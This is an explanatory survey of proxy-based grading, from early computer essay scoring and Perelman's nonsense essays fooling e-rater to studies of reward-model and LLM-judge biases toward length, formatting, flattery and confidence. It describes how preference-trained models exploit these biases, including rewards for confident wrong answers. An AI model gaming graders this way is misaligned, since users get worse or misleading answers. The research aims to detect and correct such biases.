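Ellis Page, a researcher at the University of Connecticut, began work on computer marking in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes his method. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 high-school essays. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program recorded 30 features of each one. Page then used multiple regression to weight the features so that their weighted total came as close as possible to the teachers' marks.

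| Feature | Correlation with teachers' marks |
|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 |
| Average word length | 0.51 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 |
| Length of essay in words | 0.32 |
| Number of paragraphs | 0.06 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 |
| Common words | −0.48 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a feature tracked the marks perfectly, and 0 that it had no linear relation to them. Together the 30 features had a correlation of 0.71 with the marks, which accounts for about half of the variation. Page also used weights from one set of 138 essays to score 138 essays by other students. Correlations between pairs of the five judges (four teachers and the computer) ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he concluded that the computer was indistinguishable from the teachers.

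None of the 30 features captures what an essay argues, and shuffling an essay's sentences would have left most of the counts unchanged. Yet on a second set of 256 essays, the same features predicted teachers' marks for ideas (0.72) and creativity (0.71) slightly better than their marks for mechanics (0.69). Perhaps pupils with more ideas also have larger vocabularies, or teachers credit fluent writers with ideas. The correlations are consistent with both explanations. Page's colleague Donald Marcotte found that clichés made little difference to the human markers' judgments, which suggests that the markers were not penalising stock phrases.

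Page knew he was measuring substitutes. He called the quality a reader cares about a "trin," from "intrinsic," and its countable substitute a "prox," from "approximation." The proportion of uncommon words, for example, was a substitute for apt word choice. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares such substitutes to a house full of bookshelves, whose owner is probably well read, although decorators also buy books by the foot. Page's features predicted marks among pupils writing for teachers. Pupils who know that a program is counting long words can learn some, and then the correlation no longer holds.

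### Longer essays and nonsense essays

Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the best-known critic of both human and machine marking. The SAT, a US college admission test, added a 25-minute essay in 2005. Salon (2005) reported that Perelman looked at more than 50 sample essays released by the College Board, which runs the test, and found a striking correlation between length and score. In *New SAT*, published in the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that he could guess an essay's score from across a room. He also objected that the official guide told scorers that factual errors need not affect an essay's quality. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he claimed that grading by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time.

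Perelman's samples included essays used to train scorers, which may have been unusually clear examples of each grade. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, researchers at the College Board, analysed a much larger sample of 2,820 essays in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* and found that word count explained 39% of the variation in scores. Essays with five paragraphs had the highest average score, 7.7 on a scale from 2 to 12, against 5.6 for essays with a single paragraph. The number of paragraphs made little difference once the researchers allowed for word count. They did not check how many of the five-paragraph essays followed the familiar formula.

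Even the 39% does not measure bias alone, because a writer needs some length to develop an argument. Kobrin and colleagues suggested a better test, in which scorers would mark essays that shared a topic and examples and differed only in length.

Perelman later compared tests with different time limits. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. He argues that students with little time and no preparation are graded mainly on how much they can produce. The comparison supports him, but the tests and students also differed. Assignments that allow more time also often have a word limit, which makes essays similar in length, so length can explain less of the variation in scores.

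The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American company, built a preference for one layout into its essay-scoring program, e-rater. As Perelman describes version 2.0, the organisation score compared an essay with a minimum of five paragraphs: an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. A missing part lowered the score, but a fourth main point did not raise it. The development score was the average length of these parts in words. ETS researchers found that both scores were so closely tied to total length that a word count could replace them.

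In 2014 Perelman and three students wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that turned one to three keywords into about 500 words of nonsense. To make longer essays, he interleaved the paragraphs of two outputs. He submitted 38 essays to ETS's practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admission test. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6, including one with the phrase "student is both inquisitive and tranquil." All but two of the top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words.

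This experiment showed that e-rater could give top marks to meaningless essays. It did not measure how often real candidates gain from such tricks, since they cannot use a nonsense generator during an exam. ETS replied in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) that its software could flag BABEL essays without harming essays written in good faith. Perelman answered that the new version still gave the flagged essays middling to high scores, and that candidates could use milder forms of the same strategies.

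The evidence on milder forms is mixed. Perelman cites an ETS study in which replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones raised its score only modestly. But ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested coaching schools might be the reason, because memorised passages are grammatical and well structured even when they only loosely fit the question. The program also scored African American candidates lower than human raters did, so a program that applies the same rules to everyone can still be unfair to some groups.

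### What state tests led teachers to teach

George Hillocks, an education professor at the University of Chicago, studied how writing tests affected classrooms in Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. His team interviewed more than 60 teachers and 20 administrators in each state. Hillocks (2003), in *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing*, reports that many teachers concentrated on formulaic writing, mainly the five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three paragraphs that each make one point, and a conclusion. ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* describes a stricter version, in which each middle paragraph has a topic sentence and four or five sentences of discussion, including one compound sentence.

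| State | Main features of the test | Share teaching a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 40 minutes, no information about the topic | 72% |
| Texas | Most of a school day, no information about the topic | nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | A portfolio written over a year or more | 6% |
| New York | Texts supplied for three of four essays, evidence required | 5% |

The states with the most formulaic teaching asked pupils to argue about subjects on which they had no information, and their sample papers showed that an essay could get top marks without evidence. Time pressure alone cannot explain the pattern, because Texas pupils had most of a day. High stakes alone cannot explain it either, since Hillocks describes the stakes as high in Texas and low in Illinois, where formulaic teaching was more common.

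One Texas question asked whether all teenagers should do a year of unpaid community service after high school. The writer of a top-scoring answer said that a three-month summer break is too short for students to forget what they have learned, then said from personal experience that it is easy to forget material over the summer. The official commentary praised the essay's "convincing evidence." The state's guide also gave an example of a "fully elaborated" reason. It made five claims, but the only hard fact was that the writer paid $350 a month for a Nissan sports car and its insurance. Teachers who studied these examples could reasonably conclude that more text would earn more marks.

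Teachers taught the format as early as third grade. One third-grade teacher told the researchers that her pupils learned "first, next, last" so that their essays would have three middle paragraphs, and said "we pound it, pound it, pound it!" In Texas, 61% of those interviewed thought that the test supported a good writing programme and 24% thought that it did not, so teachers were not simply giving in to a test they disliked.

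Shiken's *Book Review* (2006) criticises Hillocks's book on the project for giving percentages without sample sizes. Hillocks's later article gives approximate numbers, and with about 60 teachers per state, the gap between 72% and 5% is far too large to be a sampling accident. Its meaning is less certain, because the states may have differed before they adopted their tests, and interviews about teaching do not measure how pupils' writing changed. The contrast between states is still better evidence than any for the eight-legged essay, because similar schools worked under different rules at the same time.

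### Why effort moves to what earns marks

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Extra pay for a measured task draws effort away from the others if working more on it makes the others harder to work on. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores.

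Suppose that a pupil spends m hours practising layout, which earns marks, and a hours on argument, which does not. The pupil finds both worthwhile and values each hour at 6 points. The marks add w points for each hour on layout. The pupil chooses m and a to maximise

6m + 6a + wm − ½(m² + ma + a²)

The last part is the cost of effort. Its middle term, ma, means that time spent on either task makes the other more tiring. Setting the derivatives to zero gives m + a/2 = 6 + w and a + m/2 = 6. Suppose also that an hour on argument improves the essay three times as much as an hour on layout, so quality is m + 3a.

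| Reward for layout (w) | Hours on layout | Hours on argument | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

An examiner who looks only at layout sees performance triple while the essays get worse, even though the pupil works 12 hours instead of 8. Each extra hour on layout takes half an hour away from argument. In this example, rewarding layout therefore makes the essay worse if an hour on argument is worth more than two hours on layout, and improves it if an hour on argument is worth less than that.

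The harm also depends on that middle term. Without it, the pupil spends 6 hours on argument whatever the reward for layout. If its sign is reversed, so that practising layout makes argument easier, raising w from 0 to 3 increases the time spent on argument from 12 hours to 14. Writing an outline can help in this way when it shows a pupil that a point has no support. The model therefore predicts that rewarding structure damages substance only when the two compete for effort, and researchers have to find out by observation whether they do.

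Lederman reports an experiment at Florida International University in which students read a 4,800-word passage after researchers told them to expect an essay, a multiple-choice test or some other kind of test. All of them then took the same test, with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Those who had expected an essay did better even on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers thought these students had tried to fit the facts into a larger context.

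### The case for tests and rubrics

Wayne Au's *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control* (2007) reviewed 49 qualitative studies of how high-stakes tests affect teaching. Schools mainly responded by concentrating on the tested subjects, breaking knowledge into pieces that matched the test, and relying more on teacher-led lessons. But in a significant minority of cases, teachers covered more content and connected it better. Au concluded that the effect depends heavily on how a test is designed, which is consistent with the contrast between Illinois and New York.

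Phelps (2011) reached a much more favourable verdict from 244 qualitative studies, 93% of which reported that testing improved achievement. That figure counts verdicts and does not measure the size of the gains. The studies date back to 1910, and Phelps himself rated some of them low in rigour. Phelps also addressed a different question from Au, and both findings can be true, because pupils can learn more of what a test covers while their lessons leave out more of everything else.

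*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) is the most direct defence of rubrics. Panadero and Jonsson found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and that many assumed rubrics were only for high-stakes or final marking. The objections they reviewed, summarised in the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, include a narrower curriculum and "criteria compliance," where pupils aim to satisfy the list instead of learning. They found little empirical support for any of these objections, though the objections could still be true, since the critics had done little to test them.

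According to the summary, the remaining objections largely disappear when teachers use rubrics formatively, to guide pupils while they are still working. A pupil can then discuss a criterion, revise the essay and perhaps learn why the criterion matters. Even so, some studies find clear improvements in performance and others find very little. This defence is weaker for state examinations, where the mark comes at the end and schools have a strong interest in raising it. Training a language model on rubric scores is closer to a state examination, because the score directly determines which answers become more likely.

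Hillocks wrote a scoring guide himself, for a project at Maine West High School, near Chicago, and did not want to abolish such guides. Ninth-grade teachers spent five or six weeks on argument, and the test gave pupils crime figures and statements from people at a fictional school. Scorers looked for relevant evidence, reasons why it supported a claim, and answers to objections. Scores rose by more than 1.2 standard deviations between the start and end of the year, a very large gain. Some of the gain may reflect an ordinary year's progress, and the scorers looked for exactly what the teachers had taught.

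In one letter from the final test, a pupil wrote that vandalism cases rose from 17 to 48 and battery cases from 40 to 107, and compared the rise in crime with the growth in pupil numbers. The pupil then raised the cost of more cameras and guards as an objection and argued that safety is worth the money. The pupil still opened by stating a position and began the last paragraph with "In conclusion."

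## What preference-trained graders reward when the content is held fixed

The test for length bias that Kobrin and colleagues proposed would have required someone to write essays that differed only in length. With language models the test is easy to run, because one model can rewrite thousands of answers to be longer, more technical or more heavily formatted, and a reward model can score every version. Most graders reward features that add little or nothing to an answer. The strongest recent LLM judges do this much less, and several newer reward models now wrongly penalize length.

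### How the tests work

Researchers test how style affects a grader's choices in two ways. The first is to write two versions of an answer that differ only in a feature such as bold text, and count how often the grader picks the version with that feature. A grader that ignored bold text would pick each version about half the time. The second is to pair a good answer with a worse one, give the worse one the more attractive style, and count how often the grader still picks the good one. Preferring bold text may be defensible when the content is equal, but not when it leads the grader to pick a false answer over a true one.

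*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of the second kind. In response to a question about why leaves change colour in autumn, a short, plain answer correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments show through. A longer answer with bold text invents an "autumn hormone." The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would be expected to split almost evenly between the two, but best-of-n would still return the false answer.

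Rewriting is the weak point of both designs, because a model that adds jargon to an answer may also correct an error or drop a caveat. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rewriting twice. A model rewrites the original answer to add jargon, then rewrites the result to remove it. The paper compares only the two rewrites, so both versions carry any side effects of rewriting.

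The content can still change. In one of their illustrations, a sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A grader that prefers the longer sentence could be responding to the added detail.

### Lists, bold text and links

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, avoided most of this drift by removing formatting instead of rewriting. They collected answers from seven open models to real users' prompts, chose answers that contained a given feature, and took the feature out, which gave them 200 pairs per feature. The table shows how often five of their graders preferred the version with the feature, with ties counted as half.

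| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

All five favoured bold text, but they differed on emojis and links. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, was neutral on lists but picked bold text 98% of the time. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to remove other biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

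Fifty percent is not the right target for every feature. A link gives the reader something to check, so removing it removes content. Bold text is a cleaner case because removing it leaves the words unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the answers that people and GPT-4 had preferred in existing datasets. In nearly 50,000 human votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. When GPT-4 judged, the averages were 325 and 239. GPT-4 also favoured answers with emojis and links, which people did not. The comparison is rough because the datasets contain different answers.

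### How far graders depart from people

Bharadwaj and colleagues directly compared people and graders by showing them the same pairs of answers. They tested length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The flattery questions contained an opinion for the answer to agree with, and the vagueness questions were about language-technology research, where readers need specific answers. The human preference for each pair was the majority vote of three people. The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

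The graders picked the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Random choice would disagree in 50%, so the graders were only modestly better than chance at predicting what most people preferred on these pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models were worse than chance. The LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

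Structure was the exception. The reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases and picked the structured version about as often as people did. Their preference for lists therefore reflects human taste, at least that of people reading answers to single, short questions in English.

### How a small imbalance becomes a strong preference

All four reward models in that study were trained on the same set of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these comparisons. Annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. These preferences are mild, and in ordinary answers jargon may come with real expertise.

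On the rewritten pairs, which largely isolated each feature, people slightly disliked the five features. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The reward model had apparently learned to treat the features as signs of quality, and still did so when the quality was no longer there.

This analysis shows that the imbalance and the bias occur together, but Zhang and colleagues had already tested whether one can cause the other. They deleted the comparisons that contained the format they were testing from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The model preferred lists 51% of the time, which is close to neutral. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without it.

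| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Their full set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. The added pairs have an unusually strong effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in format. A model learns the same preference less efficiently from ordinary comparisons, where the answers usually differ in content too. Even so, a developer can't assume that a preference is harmless just because few examples express it.

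Zhang and colleagues then used four of these reward models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. All four trained models used more lists and bold text than the starting model, even the one whose reward model had received no added pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of n answers, also exploits format biases. They explained that a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content.

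Training data can create a bias, so it should also be able to reduce one. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon. For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' preference for lists had already matched people's and the new data made it weaker.

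### Length, doubt and familiar styles in newer reward models

Developers have worked on length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being any more or less correct. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a lengthened version of the correct one (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last two columns show the same tests after a correction explained in the next part of this section.

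| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Short, corrected model | Long, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

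DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was long therefore came mostly from picking the longer text. The four newer models could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, but became less accurate when the correct one was long. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues call the result overcorrection.

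These reward models were comparing a long correct solution with a short wrong one, so brevity should not decide the choice, even though a reader might well prefer 171 words to 477 for a school arithmetic problem. Some of the drop could also come from lengthening the solutions, if the rewriting made a few explanations less clear.

The penalty for expressing doubt was larger and more consistent. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and left the wrong answer unhedged. Across four sets of questions, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged correct answer over the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

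The reward models generally preferred confident answers even when they were wrong. That preference is reasonable for right answers, but an expression of doubt in a wrong answer at least warns the reader. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the doubtful version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time. A model trained on such scores would be rewarded for sounding confident whether or not its answer was right.

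Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers to realistic prompts and calculated how probable each answer was under ten different models. For each model m they then computed

familiarity to m = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same figure under the other nine models

A high value means the answer reads more like m's own writing than like the others'. All five reward models' scores correlated with this measure. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in size, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers.

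This evidence is weaker than the rest because the content was not fixed. If one language model writes better answers than another, a reward model that scored answers on quality would appear to favour the better model's style. To rule that out, researchers would need to score the same content written in several models' styles.

### Correcting a reward model from the inside

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. A reward model's last layer computes the score from a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that represents the answer. They collected the hidden states for the long and the short versions of correct solutions, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents length. They call this a probe. To score a new answer with hidden state h, they remove the part of h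 that lies along p:

corrected state = h − (p · h) p

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, p points along the first, and the score is half the first number plus the second. A long answer with state (3, 2) scores 3.5, and an equally good short one with state (1, 2) scores 2.5. The correction changes both states to (0, 2), so both answers score 2. But if the first number also depended on how complete an answer was, the correction would remove that information along with the effect of length.

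The probe reduced the length effect in every model, whether the model favored short or long solutions. AllenAI's gap between short and long solutions shrank from 25 points to about 6, but Skywork-Llama-8B's shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5. A similar probe brought the average penalty for doubt close to zero in all five models. On RewardBench 2, a general test, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe and did not change with the doubt probe.

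The length probe also helped when the reward models had to choose the best of 64 answers. For mathematics problems, the average accuracy of the chosen answer rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new probe from similar prompts, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models.

Other biases were harder to correct. When users suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models scored agreement higher 24% to 63% of the time. A probe could not reliably reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues judge that sensitivity to model styles is too entangled with content to be removed with a single direction. Even the correction for stated confidence needed tuning, because at full strength it doubled the link between confidence and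 correctness in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in Skywork-Llama-8B.

Several of the same researchers later examined such repairs more critically in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They point out that surface features tend to occur together, so when a grader stops rewarding one, the policy may exploit another. In one of their training runs, a length penalty made the policy more confident and less accurate on factual questions.

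They also found that a repair can appear to work because of how its developers measure it. One published length calibration reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the repair, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The same-prompt correlation is the relevant one in use, because best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

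### When the worse answer has the better style

RM-Bench is a standard test of whether graders favor style over substance. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports that each of the benchmark's approximately 1,330 prompts comes with correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. Pairs are "easy" when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A grader that ignored style would score about the same on all three difficulty levels.

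Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested current graders on a version with 500 prompts. GPT-6, as an LLM judge, scored 91.8% on normal pairs and 90.1% on hard ones. JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns a verdict without reasoning, scored 85.4% on normal pairs and 76.6% on hard ones. A Skywork reward model scored 70.6% on the hard pairs. It did better than GPT-6 at picking the best of four answers in a separate small sample, so resisting style is a different ability from recognising a good answer among several.

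The judges were instructed not to prefer an answer for its length or confident style, which may explain some of GPT-6's steadiness. GPT-6 could also check whether mathematics or code was correct. That does not help with an essay or advice, where there may be no correct answer to check against. GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments, compared with less than five cents for JEV.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a broader test from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For each of several surface features, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. To separate bias from inability, they counted how many of a grader's initially correct verdicts became wrong after the change.

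| Grader | Accuracy before changes | Flipped by length | Flipped by formatting | Flipped by assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% |

The last two graders were equally accurate before the changes, yet changing length flipped more than twice as many of AllenAI's verdicts as of the other's. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed this difference. Not all the flips are due to bias, because any rewriting can tip a close decision. Over all the features tested, 288 of the Skywork model's correct verdicts became wrong and 243 of its wrong ones became right, a difference that could be due to chance. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, so the changes almost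 certainly made its verdicts less accurate overall.

The same AllenAI model marked down long solutions in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. Here, on general questions, it often scored the worse answer higher when that answer was longer. A grader can penalise length on one kind of question and reward it on another, so developers have to test a reward model for length bias on the kind of prompt that the policy will train on.

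Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, used real votes instead of rewritten answers. They tested five reward models on votes from a public collection, selecting cases in which people had preferred the shorter or plainer answer. The models picked the winner only 20% to 51% of the time. The selection makes them look worse than they are, because votes against the usual preference are more often careless or idiosyncratic. Still, most of the models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were relying on style when it favored the losing answer.

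### When length and structure carry information

The main objection to all these tests is that length and structure often come with better content, as they do in school essays, so a grader that ignored them would lose useful evidence. People do tend to choose longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes.

Shinoda and colleagues show that that can have a downside. They applied two existing length corrections to FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench. One correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character, and the other estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the estimate.

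| FsfairX | Easy: better answer more elaborate | Normal: same style | Hard: worse answer more elaborate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The estimated correction reversed FsfairX's bias without making it a better grader. Its score rose 30 points on the hard pairs, where the worse answer is elaborate, but it now did badly when the better answer was elaborate, so the hard pairs alone would give a misleading picture. The fixed penalty slightly improved the overall score but somewhat lowered the score on the easy pairs. Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which suppresses the parts of the reward model that track style, avoided that loss for FsfairX but left its score on the hard pairs almost unchanged.

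A test can separate useful length from padding by varying them independently. For the question about sleep, researchers could write a short answer with its three recommendations, a padded version that repeats them in more words, and an expanded version, as long as the padded one, that adds sound advice about when to see a doctor. A good grader would score the expanded version above the padded one and not score the padded one above the short one. Length bias would raise the scores of both long versions, and overcorrection would lower them. Most of the tests above compare only short and padded answers, or mix added detail with added words, so they can't show whether a correction also lowers scores for useful material.

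Researchers should test whether structure helps readers as well as whether readers prefer it. They could present the same advice either as a list or as a paragraph and measure how much readers can follow or remember, then repeat the test with an argument whose steps depend on each other. If lists help with the advice but hurt with the argument, a good grader should favour them only for the advice.

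Reward models may not make this distinction. If people and a reward model each picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, but independently, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found disagreement of roughly 13% to 15%, which is only a little better. Their reward models had learned how often people prefer lists, but little about when people prefer them.

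## What models learn when trained on preference scores

A grader's bias matters to users only if the model learns it in training. In early experiments, preference training taught models the graders' bias toward longer answers, and it also made each model's answers to the same prompt more alike.

### Longer and less varied answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical questions, and machine-generated preferences about conversations. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

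Scores also rose, and Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the rise came from length. They grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared scores before and after training within each group. If training had only made answers longer, scores within a group would not have changed. Gains within groups made up 2% of the total gain on general questions, 27% in conversations and 53% on technical questions. The 2% is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a second run, where a stronger KL penalty kept answers shorter, the figure for general questions was 15%.

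They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. The table shows how often language models simulating annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's. For the last column, they did no training and took the longest of eight answers from the starting model.

| Comparisons | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight |
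|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The learned reward model was no better than a word count in this test. But the simulated annotators were not simply rewarding length. On general questions and conversations, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answers but did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it had to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the policy's advantage nearly disappeared in those two settings. A reward based only on length can therefore improve other qualities of the answers.

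The reward models caused most of the problem. On general questions, the reward model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.72. After the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. It had perhaps learned little besides length, although balancing may also have removed useful comparisons.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured variety in wording, meaning and logic (how often sentences from different answers contradicted each other). RLHF substantially reduced variety among answers to the same prompt.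 On some measures, it also made answers to different prompts more alike, to a lesser extent.

However, the RLHF models did better than the fine-tuned ones when GPT-4 judged the outputs, especially on inputs unlike those in training, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and performance on new tasks. The lost variety matters less for sixteen summaries of one post, which should probably agree on what the post is about, than for sixteen short stories, which should not share a plot.

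### Why a taste for familiar text would reduce variety

In the formula for the optimum, answers with equal scores keep their relative frequencies, so if graders gave equally good answers equal scores, training would preserve the variety among them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human raters don't score this way because they prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. The paper calls the resulting preference typicality bias.

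A language model that has only learned to predict text offers a rough measure of familiarity, since it gives typical answers higher probabilities. They therefore write the score as

score = true quality + α × log(old probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. The optimum from the first section is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Substituting the biased score gives an extra factor of exp(α × log(old probability) / β), which equals the old probability raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the old probability already there gives

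new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If α is positive, the power is above one, which makes large probabilities larger relative to small ones. The answers that the starting model was already most likely to give therefore become even more likely.

Suppose the starting model knows three equally funny jokes about cars and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and that α is 0.1.

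| β | Power | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.02 | 6 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% | 91% |

Although the jokes are equally good, the model ends up telling one of them almost every time. A small difference in quality would prevent this. Joke C would keep its original odds against joke A if its true quality were higher by 0.1 × log(50/20), or about 0.09, whatever the value of β. Because the bias mainly decides between answers of similar quality, it should do the most harm in creative writing, where many answers are about equally good. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same one each time, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road.

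### The evidence for typicality bias

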